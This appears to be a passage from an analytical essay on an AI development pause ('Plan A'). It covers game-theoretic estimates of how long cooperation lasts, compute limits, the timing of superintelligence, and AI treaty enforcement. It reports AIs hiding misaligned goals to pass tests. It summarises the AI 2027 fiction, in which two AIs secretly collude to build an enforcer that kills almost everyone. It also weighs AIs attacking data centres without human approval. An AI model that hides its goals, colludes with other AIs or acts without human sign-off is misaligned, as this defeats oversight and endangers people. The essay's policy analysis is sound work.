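| 24 | 5.74 | 0.067 | 0.70 |

Catch-up time falls below the critical window at month 18.9. Inspections could still deter cheating after that, but both countries would rather race, for a payoff of 1, than pay for them.

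The date moves a good deal when Gan changes his assumptions:

| Assumption | Last month in which cooperation holds |
|---|---|
| Main example | 18.9 |
| Both countries do the same verified safety research | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never starts |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
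| Equal rivals, and a 12-month lead is decisive | 12.4 |
| Equal rivals, and a six-month lead is decisive | Never starts |

Matched safety research helps an agreement last because it makes cooperation less likely to end in catastrophe and therefore more valuable. Equality between the parties makes an agreement more fragile, because a party that cheats doesn't have to catch up before it can pull ahead.

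### What the dates are worth

These inputs are illustrative, since nobody has measured what strategic control is worth to a government, and Gan chose the costs and most of the risks himself. He also assumes that overtaking the leader is valuable in itself. In the main example, a follower that cheated from the start of a three-year pause would overtake the leader, but the leader would still reach the top of the scale first after restarting. If only finishing first mattered, the follower would gain little by cheating.

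Higher risks can shorten the agreement too. The simulation behind the model gives an 80% chance of catastrophe if both countries race from the start. At that risk, a country that caught its rival cheating would rather keep waiting than restart, so its threat to restart would not deter cheating. The threat becomes believable after 6.1 months of safety research, and cooperation then holds only until month 10.4.

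A deal that meets Gan's test could also be far too weak for a government that feared for its survival. If inspectors had a 32% chance of discovering a breakout in time, 68% of breakouts would succeed. To cut that to 10%, the two countries would have to monitor six times as closely at the start of the pause, which would cost more than three times the most they would pay.

Plan A's pause is meant to last 60 months, more than three times as long as cooperation lasts in the main example. Cheaper monitoring alone would not make cooperation last that long. Gan's case with half-price monitoring stops at month 31.8 only because his pause is due to end at month 36, and a cheat would no longer have time to catch up. By his equation, cooperation in a longer pause would fail after about three years.

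But Plan A would also slow the growth of compute. It forecasts that from 2034 the world's stock of AI chips will double every one to three years rather than every six months. Gan does not run this case. Refitting his equation to a doubling time of 18 months gives cooperation that lasts until about month 50, or beyond month 60 with matched safety research. With a doubling time of one year and no matched research, cooperation lasts only until about month 34.

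Two features of Plan A would give it less time than these figures suggest. Its pause begins with far more capable AI, which in Gan's model makes research ten times as fast with the same compute. The plan also helps China catch up, and agreements between near equals are harder to sustain. On the other hand, countries in Gan's model can respond to cheating only by restarting their own projects, whereas countries under Plan A could destroy the cheat's data centres.

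### Slowing the clock

The most direct remedy is to limit compute, because a follower that gets no more chips does not become faster while it waits. If compute stopped growing, the response window in Gan's model would stop shrinking.

Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* criticises Plan A for letting the stock of chips grow in its early years, which it compares to piling up dry wood near a fire. Under the plan, compute grows about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. By the plan's own estimate, each tenfold increase makes runaway self-improvement about five times faster. If the deal broke down in 2033, a year's progress might take two weeks. By 2040, it might take less than a day. One reader of the paper replied that some experiments take a week however many chips a laboratory has, so the one-day figure is probably too low. But even a few weeks could be too little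 time for governments to respond.

The threat to destroy data centres is supposed to deter cheating, but Forethought doubts that governments would carry it out. If the United States cheated and China attacked its data centres, the United States would attack China's. Fear of retaliation, which deters nuclear attacks, would here deter China from punishing the cheating. The exchange would also leave China further behind. In 2040 it would have a little over half as much compute as the United States before the attacks, but only a tenth as much if both sides were left with the older chips they had kept in storage.

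Forethought favours halting construction of chip factories and data centres at first and letting AI improve slowly through better methods. One disadvantage is that AI may become harder to supervise. Developers with plenty of compute can use large models that reason in text people can read, while more efficient models might reason in ways nobody can follow. Better methods could also leak to hidden projects. Forethought still prefers to limit chips first because building data centres later is much easier than persuading their owners to destroy them. This is a good reason to limit chips in the years before anyone knows how well inspections work.

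Another reader of the scenario asked why governments that could agree to Plan A would not go further and dismantle the chip industry. If they destroyed the factories and their machines, a new race could not begin for 10 to 20 years. The AI Futures Project conceded that this might be as good as Plan A or better. It mainly worried that a secret project with 100,000 chips would matter much more in a world that had given up its other chips. The reader answered that spies would probably find such a project, and that its chips would wear out after about five years.

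### The case against a long delay

Astral Codex Ten gives three reasons for finishing the transition within a decade or two: agreements between rivals tend to break down, a project using the hidden 1.5% of chips might achieve runaway self-improvement after somewhat more than a decade, and inspections will stop working as dangerous models come to need fewer chips. A long wait would also leave people exposed to nuclear war and engineered pandemics, which advanced AI might help prevent.

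In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), Nick Bostrom makes a case for speed that considers only people alive today. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, because without superintelligence everyone alive will eventually die of age or disease. Suppose a person can expect to live 40 more years without superintelligence and 1,000 more with a safe one. If life expectancy were all that mattered, that person should accept any risk of catastrophe below 96%.

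Governments may still have reason to delay building superintelligence, because waiting could make it safer. About 0.75% of the world's people die each year, so from the point of view of people alive today, another year's delay is worthwhile if it raises the chance of a good outcome by more than 0.75% of its current level.

Gan's simulation suggests roughly when extending a joint pause stops being worthwhile. Extending it from one year to two cuts the risk of catastrophe from 27% to 7%, which easily justifies the deaths that occur during the extra year. Extending it from three years to four cuts the risk only from 2.3% to 1.5%, which is close to break-even. These figures assume that the danger ends once the first country completes its AI. If each country's development stayed dangerous until its own AI was complete, even a two-year pause would leave a 79% risk.

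Bostrom finds that under many assumptions the best course is to reach high capability quickly and then pause briefly before full use. Plan A is similar but has a longer pause. Fewer people would die during that pause than today's death rate suggests, because AI as good as the best human scientists would already be curing diseases. The case for speed is much weaker if future generations count. In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), Bostrom calculated that cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point could justify a delay of more than ten million years.

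People who don't expect superintelligence soon object that a pause would give up medical advances and economic growth to prevent something that was not going to happen. Buterin suggests that the two camps agree now on which events would make a slowdown reasonable, such as unemployment above 25%. Zvi likes the idea but doubts that anyone would honour the agreement, since AI developers have passed many supposed red lines with little reaction.

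### Who decides that the pause can end

Under Plan A, the American and Chinese governments would decide together when to end the pause, with advice from their AIs. China would be catching up during the pause and would want it to continue until it had drawn level, while the United States would want to end it before then. Both could disguise these selfish preferences as judgements about safety.

The AIs' advice would be hard to assess because the AIs would be helping to judge their own trustworthiness. Kokotajlo warns that an AI with the wrong goals might hide them until it no longer had to, so passing every test would not prove it safe. Nate Soares of MIRI expects people working with AIs on the problem to reach wrong answers. He thinks the honest conclusion may be that nobody should build superintelligence with anything like present methods, but doubts that people would listen. He would prefer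 a complete halt, though he thinks attempting Plan A might produce the evidence that persuades leaders to order one.

A 2025 public statement signed by tens of thousands of people called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it would be safe and controllable. This is a higher standard than the consent of two governments. Requiring scientific consensus would make it harder for governments to restart development for strategic reasons, provided that they did not choose the scientists. The requirement for public support is hard to apply in China or Russia, where people cannot freely oppose the government.

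Governments could avoid arguing over when to end the pause by fixing a date in advance. In Gan's model, a fixed date discourages cheating near the end, because the rival will restart before a cheater can overtake it. But the pause would then end on that date whether or not the research had succeeded. A safer rule would keep the pause until both governments agreed to end it, then raise the ceiling in small steps, with time to test each new level. Kokotajlo expects developers to have to pause and restart several times before reaching superintelligence.

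### Could AI enforce the treaty?

An AI that neither government could bribe, replace or overrule might solve the commitment problem. A weaker state would no longer have to trust its rival's future leaders to keep an agreement, because the AI would enforce it.

*AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project's earlier scenario, describes such a machine. In one of its two endings, the most powerful American and Chinese AIs negotiate a peace treaty and jointly design a successor, Consensus-1, to enforce it. People from both countries help make new chips that destroy themselves if anyone tries to run a different AI on them. As these chips replace the old ones, Consensus-1 takes over everything the earlier systems controlled, and the threat of war disappears. But both original AIs had secretly been pursuing their own goals and built Consensus-1 to serve those goals. In 2030, Consensus-1 kills almost everyone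 with biological weapons.

The story is fiction, but it illustrates a weakness in any jointly built enforcer. Each government would rely on its own AI to find traps in the design, and this check would protect nobody if the two AIs had more in common with each other than with the people they worked for. The self-destroying chips that stop either government from cheating would also stop both from correcting a mistake. Even an honest enforcer would be a singleton if neither power could escape it, and it might enforce a badly written clause for centuries.

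Governments could safely give an AI enforcer this much power only after learning how to check its goals, which is the main problem the pause is meant to give them time to solve. Such an AI might therefore help keep the peace after the transition, but people would have to maintain the pause without it.

Forethought suggests a more limited role, in which highly reliable AIs would bomb a cheat's data centres without waiting for human approval. This would make the threat more believable, since a president might hesitate for days. But hesitation can also prevent a disaster. In September 1983 a Soviet early-warning system reported that the United States had launched five missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged that a real attack would have been much larger and correctly reported a false alarm. Even a 2% yearly chance of a mistaken attack would add up to almost 10% over a five-year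 pause.

An AI would be much less dangerous if it could only switch off research chips, and only until officials from both countries had examined the evidence. A laboratory would lose a few days' work after a false alarm. The AI would still need protection from hackers, and a state might find a way to keep its chips running. But governments could test the AI during the pause and shut it down if it failed.
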